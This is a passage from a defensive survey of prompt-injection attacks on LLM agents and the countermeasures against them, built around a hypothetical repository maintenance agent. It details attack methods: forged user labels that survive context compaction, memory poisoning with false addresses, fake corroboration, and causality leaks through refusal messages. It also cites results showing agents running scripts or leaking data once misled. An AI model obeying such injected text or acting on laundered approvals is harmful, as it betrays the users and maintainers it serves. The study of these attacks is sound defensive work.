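A deployer should expect results closer to the second and third rows, because a working agent constantly meets new situations. For the GitHub agent alone, the rules blocked 90.5% of injections and allowed 76.9% of benign runs. The 76.9% looks like 10 runs out of 13, so it could easily change with more data. On a larger set of tasks that Sequeira and Iqbal generated, the trained classifier did much better, allowing 96.4% of benign runs overall and 91.8% for GitHub.

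Two design choices weaken Agent-Sentry's protection. The version with rules allows an action if no rule applies, whereas the trusted-action policy refuses a consequential call unless the labels permit it. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or invented the value. An agent misled by an injection may report that an account number came from the user. Agent-Sentry catches many false reports by looking for the value in the source the agent named and in the untrusted text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce the reliance on the agent's reports but don't remove it.

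### Influence that leaves no copied text

Searching for a copied value finds an account number that the agent took from an email, but it misses text that the model has reworded. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), hidden text on a web page made a research agent paraphrase a confidential patient note in a memo. The memo revealed the patient's diagnosis and treatment but shared no exact passage with the web page.

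Sometimes the call contains nothing from the stranger's text. Suppose a bug report convinces the maintenance agent that the oldest release branch is corrupt, and the agent deletes that branch, taking its name from the repository's own list. Every argument of the call then has a trusted source. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source, but this deletion would be an exception.

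Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find such influence in the logs after a run has ended. It looks for copied passages first, and then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it replaces the suspect text with something neutral and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call. They tested it on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted text really did influence a sensitive action:

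| | Influences found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| A simplified version of FIDES | 108 | 106 |

NeuroTaint found all 45 cases in which part of the text survived word for word. It also found 75 of the 85 cases detectable only by meaning, and 37 of the 40 in which the text had affected only the agent's decision.

The comparison is unfair to FIDES. The simplified version flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also looked only for a path from an untrusted tool to a sensitive one. The full system described by Costa and colleagues marks the whole context as untrusted once the model has read a stranger's text, so a reworded passage keeps its label without any search for similarities. The same rule would cover the deleted branch, but it also marks actions the text had nothing to do with, such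 as closing issue 12.

NeuroTaint can't replace the labels, because it works only after the action has happened. The maintainers could use it to find out from their logs how often strangers' reports change what the agent does.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, notes that a text can influence a decision without justifying it. A label records only that a text may have influenced the decision. A sound bug report and a malicious one both make the context untrusted, and someone still has to judge whether the report supports the fix. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also list FIDES, Agent-Sentry and NeuroTaint as preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and advise readers to give conclusions in this area less weight for that reason.

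### Whether labels cost too much

Li and colleagues argue that defences like CaMeL look practical only because the usual tests are too easy. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing data, while every task in AgentDyn does. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the models Li and colleagues tried.

This is strong evidence against fixing the whole plan in advance, at least for open-ended work. It also helps interpret Sequeira and Iqbal's 31.0% for CaMeL. If that figure is an average over their seven simulated agents, and CaMeL completed nothing for the three from AgentDyn, then CaMeL would have averaged about 54% on the four from AgentDojo.

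CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is weaker evidence against labels. FIDES and Prudentia also use labels, but they let the agent read the data and change its plan, then require approval for what it does next, so the zero doesn't show how they would perform there. CaMeL's policies may also have contributed to the result, since it needs extensive ones for each set of tasks, which is why *AutoDojo* leaves it out of its own AgentDyn tests.

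Kolluri and colleagues reply that researchers usually make an unfair comparison, between the tasks a protected agent completes without any approvals and those an unprotected agent completes when it is allowed to do anything. In many real products, a person has to approve the unprotected agent's actions. When Kolluri and colleagues allowed approvals for both, adding labels to the basic agent left utility unchanged and reduced approvals by about a third. This is a good argument for labels if the deployer already asks people to approve actions, but not if the agent has to run unattended.

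The maintainers are in between. Their agent can sort reports and draft replies in an untrusted context, because a maintainer posts the replies. For a code fix, a maintainer could read and endorse the bug report before the agent starts, which means one interruption per bug. If she overlooks an injection, the labels give no further protection in that run, because the report now counts as trusted. A learned check like Agent-Sentry's could still flag an unusual call, since it goes by the tool that fetched the report, regardless of her endorsement.

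## Limiting what an admitted input can cause

Labels let the software track when a stranger's text may have influenced the agent, but the deployer still has to decide what the agent may do afterward. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent must not be able to use any tool that could damage the system or reveal private data. Its output must also be safe for whoever receives it. For example, a reply shouldn't contain a link that sends private data to an attacker's server, or text that would mislead the agent in a later run.

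They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current kinds of language model, so they propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs, including Willison's Dual LLM pattern.

### Five patterns for narrower agents

An action selector responds to a request by choosing from a fixed list of actions, and it never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to her last order or to the page for changing her password. In the repository, a maintainer could ask for recent crash reports, and the agent would choose a saved search whose results go straight to her screen. Nothing in the reports can affect the agent, but the agent can't summarise or answer them either.

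With plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside content, and the software refuses any call not on the list. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email her boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. The maintenance agent could answer an issue this way by planning to fetch the issue, draft a reply and post it under the same issue. Code-then-execute, as in CaMeL, replaces the list with a short program and has the same weakness.

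In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) object that fixed plans break even when nobody is attacking. In one example, an agent has to plot last week's sales, but the billing service has moved its data to a new address. An agent that can't revise its plan will just repeat the failed call. The plan could include branches for foreseeable errors, but debugging produces errors that nobody foresaw, and an attacker who can cause a particular error can choose which branch the agent takes.

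Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. A separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. The maintainers could use this pattern to count how many open issues concern the installer, although a stranger could still add fifty to the count by opening fifty issues.

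Context minimisation protects against harmful text in the user's own request. The agent translates the request into something like a database query, and the software deletes the request before the model writes its answer. A customer who asks for a car quote and tries to talk the agent into a large discount would then get the usual offers. In a medical example, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, and a doctor or a database supplies the diagnosis. The summary may repeat part of the patient's message, so a stronger version of the pattern deletes the summary too. If the maintainers let any commenter summon their agent, it could turn each question into a search of the documentation and answer from the results alone, though the answers would probably fit the questions less well.

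None of these five patterns lets an agent fix a bug from a stranger's report. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent uses the Dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strict description of the available functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent never sees the documentation's explanations or examples. It could perhaps manage without them for a well-known library, but Jacob and colleagues' results suggest that it would fix fewer bugs.

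### The lethal trifecta

A deployer whose agent doesn't fit any pattern can at least avoid giving it certain powers together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An agent can leak data just by loading an image or showing a link for the user to click, so ways to send data out are easy to overlook. The maintenance agent reads strangers' issues and posts public comments, so it already has two of the three powers. It gains the third if its access token also covers private repositories, as in Invariant Labs' attack. Willison uses that attack as an example because a single tool supplied all three powers.

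The trifecta concerns only data theft. An agent with no access to private data could still close valid bug reports or propose code with a hidden flaw if a stranger's text led it to.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these harms. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

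- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The maintainers could apply the rule by dividing the work into different runs:

| Run | Properties | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Answering strangers' questions | A and C | Private files, and any means of changing the code |
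| Investigating a crash with private server logs | A and B | Public comments; only maintainers can read its report |
| Updating the code | B and C | Any text that a maintainer did not write |

An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The loss must be permanent, because an injection from the web may still be in the agent's context. A new session clears the context, but that doesn't help if the agent then reads notes it made from the same pages.

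According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram that accompanies the rule labels every combination of two properties "Safe". This is too strong, and Meta claims less in the text. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of an injection and does not cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in a reply. Meta also warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail. The run that answers strangers' questions could still post abuse in the project's name.

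The rule also depends on what the deployer considers sensitive. A public repository contains no secrets, but many people may run its code, so the maintainers should treat permission to change that code as property B.

Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects instead that an agent with A and B may depend on users to approve its actions. The vendor thinks users handle this burden badly.

### Checking each call at the tool

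The maintenance agent has to post comments, but not under every issue. Removing the tool would be too strict, so the software has to check each call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values.

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited the public code of three products: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks for building agents, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which lets agents handle payments. All three let developers choose the agent's tools, but none checks the values in each call against a policy by default. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the agent has permission to pay that account. Developers can add a permission check themselves, and Stripe's servers may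 apply other checks that the audit did not cover.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call of the kind a misled model might produce, which changed a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried it out on a simulated system. ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to sit between the model and the tools, refused the same call. It allows a call only if:

1. The policy covers the tool.
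2. Every restricted value, such as an account number, is on an approved list.
3. Any amount of money is a real number between zero and a set limit.
4. The request has a unique key, where the policy requires one, so that the same payment can't go through twice.

ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error during the check. An early version let through the value NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for undefined results, because it checked only whether the amount exceeded the limit. NaN never counts as greater than anything.

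In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks. Over 40 rounds, it also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These are small tests by the program's author, but the design is sound as long as the lists come from outside the model. If the agent could add an account to the approved list, an injection could make it do so.

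Fixed rules can still be too strict or too loose. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule that lets an agent send money only to a recipient named in the user's request. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account details are in the bill. If she asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule allows the payment, even if the agent got an inflated price from a malicious web page.

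OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The policy may permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. So besides checking values like the vendor and the amount, the deployer needs a rule about which kinds of action belong to the task.

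The maintainers could allow comments only under the issue that started the run and refuse every attempt to merge code or edit the release scripts. But these checks, like IntentCap's field rules, do little about unsafe code in a proposal.

### Holding back the agent's writes

GitHub delays the agent's actions until software has checked them. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can only read from GitHub while it runs. When it tries to post a comment or propose a change, the software stores the request. After the agent has finished, fixed programs go through the stored requests:

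- They remove any type of change that the maintainers haven't permitted.
- They enforce limits on quantity, such as three pull requests per run.
- They screen the text, for example to remove secrets and web addresses.

Nothing takes effect during the run, so a misled agent can't see which requests succeeded and adjust the next one. The limits on quantity stop it from flooding the project with comments. GitHub keeps passwords and access tokens in separate programs, where the agent can't read them, and a firewall restricts the agent's network access.

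These checks can't detect a false comment or a harmful code change. In the GitLost demonstration, the leak was a comment that the workflow had permission to post. A screen for secrets would probably catch an access token but might miss an ordinary private document.

### Why people approve harmful steps

A maintainer accepts or rejects every code change in the repository, so she is the last check before a change takes effect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that such checks may be unreliable because people get tired, stop reading prompts that annoy them, and tend to trust a computer's output too much when they lack expertise. The research they cite is about mental fatigue, app notifications and algorithmic advice, so it supports their argument only indirectly.

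An attacker can also make a harmful step look like part of the task. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, the steps to reproduce a bug include downloading and running a script. The script seems relevant, and human programmers follow such instructions too.

Sometimes the harmful step never appears in an approval request. A misled coding agent that needs permission to install a malicious package could instead write code that depends on it. When the program fails to run, the developer may install the package herself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this possibility and another in which the agent hides a web request in the code it writes.

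Users may consider confirmation requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. Willison warns that people who have to confirm everything will soon click "yes" to everything, and he likes Google's idea of asking only about riskier actions. In Google's example, the software blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500.

The approval request should also show what the call will do. OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. Software should take these details from the call itself, because a misled model may describe the call wrongly, as Choi and colleagues demonstrated. For code changes, the software could list new dependencies and deleted tests at the top of the proposal.

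Fixed rules should block some changes before they reach a reviewer. In another of OpenAI's examples, text in a repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The rules block both, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot them in a long proposal. The agent can still waste time or propose other harmful code, but it can't merge its own proposals.

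Agents still need people to clarify ambiguous requests. If a user asks for a summary of her urgent emails, even a perfect model can't determine which ones she considers urgent. Xiang and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for clarification at the start, to avoid frequent interruptions later.

### How well models resist injections

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences that rely on prompts, training or detection. The reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero, usually against a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who try several texts, see how the defended system responds and improve the most promising ones. The researchers automated this process in several ways and also held a competition with over 500 human participants.

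Two of the twelve defences aim to stop users from obtaining harmful content. These are the automated results for eight of the others:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
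| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. In a selected set of scenarios, human attackers together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search.

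The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the automated search had access to each filter's confidence score. An outsider who opens an issue wouldn't see that score, but could practise on their own copy of any filter that is free to download. None of the twelve defences was a fixed limit on the agent's actions, so the results don't show how well such limits withstand attack.

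More recent models vary widely in how often they follow an injection. Mellafe Zuvic reports 2026 tests of 27 models in which the injection presented an unauthorised call as a necessary part of the user's task. The tests counted attempted calls, which the software blocked from having any real effect. The 15 flagship models attempted the call 18.9% of the time on average, and the 12 cheaper ones 60.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 98% of the time. A deployer that switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose much of the resistance that the vendor reports for its best one.

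How the injection presents the call also matters. In a separate set of 46 cases, GLM-4.7 attempted the call 28.3% of the time when the injection was crude, and always did so when the call seemed to be part of the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's result of zero is encouraging, but it comes from attacks prepared in advance, and several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against such attacks.

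### Whether trained resistance should carry any weight

Willison points out that a product that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. If each attempt against the maintenance agent has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 14 attempts give a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. Anyone can open 14 issues, and an attacker who learns from each failure will probably need fewer. But 14 suspicious issues might get the attacker banned, so resistance that forces repeated attempts has some value.

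Willison also doubts that AI-based checks add much to fixed rules, because such checks can't guarantee anything. Google combines a policy engine that applies fixed rules with models trained to resist injections and other models that look for them. It concedes that the AI-based layer is not enough on its own for critical or irreversible actions. OpenAI similarly says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

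Xiang and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't cover every decision. When the billing service moves its data, something has to judge whether the new address serves the user's task or adds a risky source. They would let a model decide, but show it only a structured record of the proposed change, not the web page or error message that prompted it. They also suggest having the agent state which instructions it intends to follow. Software would trace each instruction to its source and, if it came from outside, block it or ask the user.

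They accept that this offers no guarantee. They aim to make attacks harder, and they note that human assistants also fall for phishing emails. A structured record reduces the attacker's influence but may not remove it, because the new address in the record could be the attacker's.

Google and OpenAI agree with Willison that the most harmful actions need fixed limits. The maintainers should therefore use such limits to keep the agent from merging code or reading private repositories. They can rely on the model's resistance for lesser harms, such as a rude draft reply that a maintainer would delete.

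An agent that resists injected instructions also has to decide whether to trust the rest of the document. Xiang and colleagues think that in many settings, a model that finds and ignores an injection in a web page should probably stop using that page altogether.

### Biased judgements and false summaries

An agent can obey every limit on its actions and still give bad advice. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. When an author adds a claim that leading experts admire the paper, the agent gives the paper a better review, even though the claim contains no instruction and the agent makes no forbidden tool call.

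They define the missing protection, which they call judgment integrity, as follows. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be an addition to the data that wouldn't change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly. The decision should then stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

None of the eleven defences that Qu and colleagues compare fully protects the agent's judgement. Five protect it partially, mostly by detecting or removing suspicious text. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting instructions and data flows, but as not protecting judgement at all. Judgement is hard to protect because the agent needs the untrusted text as evidence. Software can keep a stranger from choosing the recipient of a payment, but an agent reviewing a paper has to read the paper to assess it.

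Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this property is too vague to be useful. They reply that a gap other defences overlook is worth naming, even if nobody can close it yet. An agent with perfect judgment integrity could also still be fooled by convincing false evidence. Suppose the maintenance agent ranks bug reports by urgency. If a stranger claims that famous programmers share her concern, the ranking shouldn't change. But if she invents a convincing crash log, even someone who reasoned correctly might believe it.

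Summaries can mislead in the same way, and requiring exact quotations doesn't fully solve this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing passages from the official leaflet. It can't invent text, but a user could still manipulate it into leaving out a warning. A maintainer deciding whether to endorse a bug report should read the report itself, because the agent's summary may omit the part that would have made her suspicious.

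The maintainers can reduce the risk by having a separate model assess each report, so that one stranger's text can't discredit another's. They can also check a report against evidence its author didn't write, for example by running the steps that supposedly cause the crash on a machine with no network access or private files. This would show whether the program crashes, but not how many people the crash affects.

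## Agent output that returns through memory, summaries and error messages

A note in the maintainers' own folder looks trustworthy, even if the agent based it on a stranger's bug report. Suppose a stranger opens an issue claiming that the installer's files have moved to a new download server, which the stranger controls. The claim can then pass through five steps:

| Step | What happens | Record of the origin |
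|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent fetches the issue | The author's account number |
| Summarise | The agent writes a sentence giving the new server's address | None |
| Store | The software saves the sentence in the notes folder | The folder, which suggests that the agent is the source |
| Retrieve | Weeks later, the software adds the note to a run about broken downloads | The same folder |
| Act | The agent proposes a code change that contains the stranger's address | The agent's name on the proposal |

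The origin disappears when the agent summarises the issue, so anyone who later judges the note by its folder will take it for the project's own knowledge. This is laundering, in which an agent or its software loses the untrusted origin of text by summarising, copying or storing it, and the text later passes as trusted. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an agent's memory to influence later runs. The effect of one successful attack can last for months, and the run that does the damage may read nothing from outsiders except the note.

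### How outside text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four occasions on which an agent writes to its long-term memory:

- Text in the context tells it to remember something.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
- The context fills up or a session ends, and the software has the model summarise what happened.
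- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

A filter may catch an outsider's command to remember something, but it will have much more trouble detecting a plausible false fact that the agent's own instructions lead it to save. Saved procedures can also get worse with use. Some agents revise a procedure after each run and treat every step that caused no error as confirmed, so a harmful step that runs without error becomes an established part of the procedure.

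Dash and colleagues tested such attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent. On average, about half of them succeeded, and agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, traced a false memory to the action it later caused. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches a personal assistant by email or calendar invitation. In one scenario, the attacker sends an email with a false new address for a colleague. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

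The study tested five memory systems with four models on 16 scenarios, starting each test with the memory of a simulated working week. The attacker's content entered the memory about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time. Mem0 and ExpeL stored it less often than the other systems because they rewrite what they save and sometimes lost the attacker's content. None of the agents had a defence. All four models were small or inexpensive, so a flagship model might act on fewer false memories.

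Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, in which a model judges each candidate memory before the software saves it. In the middle of its three settings, the model gives four scores from 0 to 1: future usefulness (u), reliability (r), how close the content is to an instruction (t), and how identifiable and close to the user its origin is (o). The software saves the memory only if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t × (1 − o) < 0.6

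An instruction in an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, which gives 0.8, so the software rejects it. Contact information has a t of only 0.1, so a false address in the same email gives 0.08 and passes. If the judge rates the address as essential but unreliable (u = 1, r = 0), its usefulness is 0.6, which also passes. By this arithmetic, the middle setting would admit the false address from GhostWriter's own scenario. The strictest setting separately checks for content that could redirect messages, and a second screen can examine memories when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces the attack's success with little loss of utility. But in every setting a model judges text that an attacker may have written, so passing AM-Sentry's filter doesn't justify calling a memory trusted.

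For the attack to last, the user also has to overlook the false memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests whether an agent stores a false fact or preference from an email, fails to mention it, and acts on it later. Some of its 108 cases involve agents that process email in the background, when nobody is watching. The maintainers could make false memories easier to spot by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, list every new memory at the end of a run.

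### Notes that pass for the user's own wishes

A summary can make a stranger's suggestion look like the user's own preference. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends resuming a particular workflow, which the agent's memory then records as one the user follows. The record can do harm without containing any suspicious wording, because the claim now carries the user's authority.

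In their tests, the agent first reads outside content, which a model condenses into a memory. In a later task, the agent retrieves the memory and may take a high-risk action that the user never requested. When Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, wrote the memories, 93.3% of 30 invented attacks succeeded, as did 49% of 96 attacks based on AgentDojo.

Memory can be unsafe even when few attacks succeed. With memories from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, only 8.3% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but 99% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or gave it similar authority. Those memories could do harm in another task or with another model.

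Instructing the model to mention its sources in the memory didn't help. In the tests with Qwen2.5-3B, 96.7% of the invented attacks succeeded with this instruction and 86.7% without it. Checking an ordinary summary for signs of an outside origin also left the rate at 86.7%, because the summary had already removed those signs.

Xu and colleagues instead keep the origin in separate fields that the model can't change. Their firewall ranks origins as follows:

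unknown < external < trusted tool < user's history < confirmed by the user < system

Each claim in a memory takes the lowest rank among its sources. Before a tool call, the software looks for the memories that supplied important values, such as a recipient or a web address. If several memories could have supplied a value, it uses the lowest of their ranks. A call that only reads something needs a rank of "external" or higher. Purchases, password changes and other calls with outside effects need "confirmed by the user".

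No unauthorised high-risk action got past the firewall while its records were intact. When 20% of the origin records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The legitimate high-risk actions in the tests already had the user's confirmation on record, so the tests don't measure how often a deployed agent would have to ask for it.

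Software can also lose a correct label by keeping it for only one session. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this with false company policies in a document store that several agents shared. FIDES, the labelling system described earlier, was not designed to carry labels across sessions. In 101 of 110 cases, the document's label was gone when an agent retrieved it in the next session, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Saving the label in the store with the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

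The harm is also easy to misdiagnose. Ahad and colleagues took 64 failures that a poisoned document had caused and applied a published method for tracing agent failures. The method attributed all 64 to the model. A company that retrained its model in response would leave the document in the store, and the failures would return.

### Summaries in long sessions

An agent can launder text even without long-term memory when its software replaces an overlong context with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) shows that some coding agents erase the record of where each message came from just before compaction.

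During the session, the software records whether each message came from the user or from a tool. To summarise the session, some agents join all the messages into one string and mark each speaker with a text label. An outsider can put a fake user label in a web page, followed by an approval that the user never gave. In the joined text, this looks the same as a real user message. Other agents pass the messages to the summarising model separately, with each speaker's role in a field that the web page can't alter.

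Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged approval in conversations for nine coding agents and ran each agent's compaction step 15 times, using three models:

| Agent | How it passes on the conversation | Summaries that attributed the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | As one string | 15 of 15 for each |
| OpenHands | As one string | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | As one string | 13 of 15 |
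| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | As separate messages | 0 of 15 for each |

In another test with pi, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the counterfeit label and 6% with the same words but no label. Developers can therefore prevent most of these attacks by altering any such label in outside text before combining the messages. Keeping the messages separate is better still, though the attacker's command often survived in summaries made that way too, correctly attributed to a document. The summary still contains outside text and should count as untrusted.

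A live test with pi shows how a summary can reverse the agent's judgement. A scripted user asked for help with failing tests, and the agent fetched a setup guide containing a forged approval to run a script. The agent inspected the script and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. In one of these, the summary still listed the agent's security concerns but added that the user had approved the script. In six sessions without the forged line, the agent ran the script once at the start, and in the other five it did not run it after compaction. The numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but the forged line is the likely cause because the paired sessions were otherwise identical.

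The refusal helps if it is kept during compaction. When Dabirsiaghi put a thorough security review in the transcript, the agent ran the script in only one of 40 trials with forged text. Software could preserve such warnings word for word when it compacts the transcript.

A forged restriction can also do harm. In one test, agents had to plan a change to a particular file. They avoided the file in 98% of cases when the user had told them to leave it alone, in 92% when the instruction came from planted text, and in 6% when there was no such instruction. A stranger could plant a restriction like this to keep the maintenance agent away from a file that contains a flaw.

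Compacting again doesn't remove the forgery. Over five rounds with pi, the share of summaries that attributed the planted text to the user stayed at 67%. Software can compare each statement the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages, which it still has. This check caught 77% of laundered approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate statements, but Dabirsiaghi didn't test it against attackers who imitate the user's wording. It is simpler to keep the user's messages unchanged beside the summary and take instructions only from those messages.

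### Authority that stays with the origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes by which outside text can gain authority:

- Self-summary: the agent rewrites the text as its own note.
- Echo by a trusted tool: a tool that the deployer trusts returns text that an outsider supplied.
- Manufactured corroboration: an attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it seems to have independent support.

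To close these routes, the software labels each item by the channel it arrived through, never by its content. Material from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, but outside text can't. Anything the agent derives from outside text keeps the outside label, and a tool's output takes the least trusted label among its inputs.

Before the agent can act on a value from outside text, at least two independent trusted parties must confirm the value, or the user must approve the action. The approval is valid once, for one tool call with its exact values, so an attacker can't change the recipient afterwards.

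### Three copies of one claim

Suppose the stranger with the download server repeats the claim from a second account and on a web page. The agent now has three sources for the new address and wants to put it in the installer. Under Louck's rule, the software counts only the independent trusted parties that confirm the address:

| Evidence, added in order | Label | Confirmations so far |
|---|---|---|
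| The stranger's issue | Untrusted | 0 |
| A comment from the second account | Untrusted | 0 |
| The web page | Untrusted | 0 |
| The agent's note that three sources agree | Untrusted, because of its sources | 0 |
| The result of a search through the agent's notes | Untrusted, because of its input | 0 |
| The project's release record, which only maintainers can edit | Trusted | 1 |
| The hosting company's signed record of the project's servers | Trusted and independent | 2 |

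The software would refuse the change or ask a maintainer after the first five rows, and would allow it only after the last row. If the address in the release record was copied from the hosting company, the two would share a source and count as one confirmation.

In one of Louck's tests, the attacker controlled two trusted parties that shared a source. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the software counted the parties separately and never when it accounted for the shared source. When the attacker controlled two independent parties, attacks also succeeded 67% of the time, until Louck raised the number of parties required to three.

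Repetition may also affect which claims reach a summary, but the evidence is mixed. Dash and colleagues describe attacks that repeat a claim because compaction treats repetition as a sign of importance. When Dabirsiaghi planted a forged approval four times instead of once, it still reached every summary but was less prominent. The agent acted on it in none of five runs, compared with two of five for a single copy. Under Louck's rule, neither effect matters because repeated claims from outsiders add no confirmations.

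### What the machine-checked result proves

Louck described the rule in a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. A program then checked all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an outside item led to a consequential action without the required confirmations or the user's approval. When items were judged by their content, or by a record of their sources that summarising could erase, the program found a sequence of steps that broke the rule.

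A second check started from every state that meets the safety conditions and confirmed that each possible step preserves them. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of notes and sessions, but has no complete machine-checked proof.

The result is partly built in, because the model allows an action only under the same condition that the program checks. It is still useful, since it confirms that no sequence of summaries and copies in the model gets around the rule. But it rests on assumptions that a real deployment may not meet:

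- The software gives every item the correct label when it arrives.
- The trusted parties really are independent.
- The software can tell which memory supplied the value the agent used, even if the agent pieced the value together from several fragments.

The rule also doesn't stop an untrusted note from biasing what the agent tells a maintainer, as long as the agent takes no consequential action.

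In tests with eight models, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones succeeded against agents with no defence. With Louck's rule, none of the 192 attempts by each route succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2%. The comparison with other defences is less informative. For example, the stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES treats memory as clean, so it lets stored attacks through by definition.

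### What a refusal gives away

Agent output can also return within a single run. When the agent requests a tool call and the software refuses it, the refusal enters the context as a new message. Chinaei points out that this message can leak information even though the call never happened.

Suppose a bug report leads the maintenance agent to request a private file about an unannounced security hole. The software returns a permission error. It would have returned a different reply if no such file existed, so the agent can infer that the file exists and say so in a public comment. The comment contains nothing from the file, so software that only tracks the file's contents would not stop it. Chinaei calls this causality laundering.

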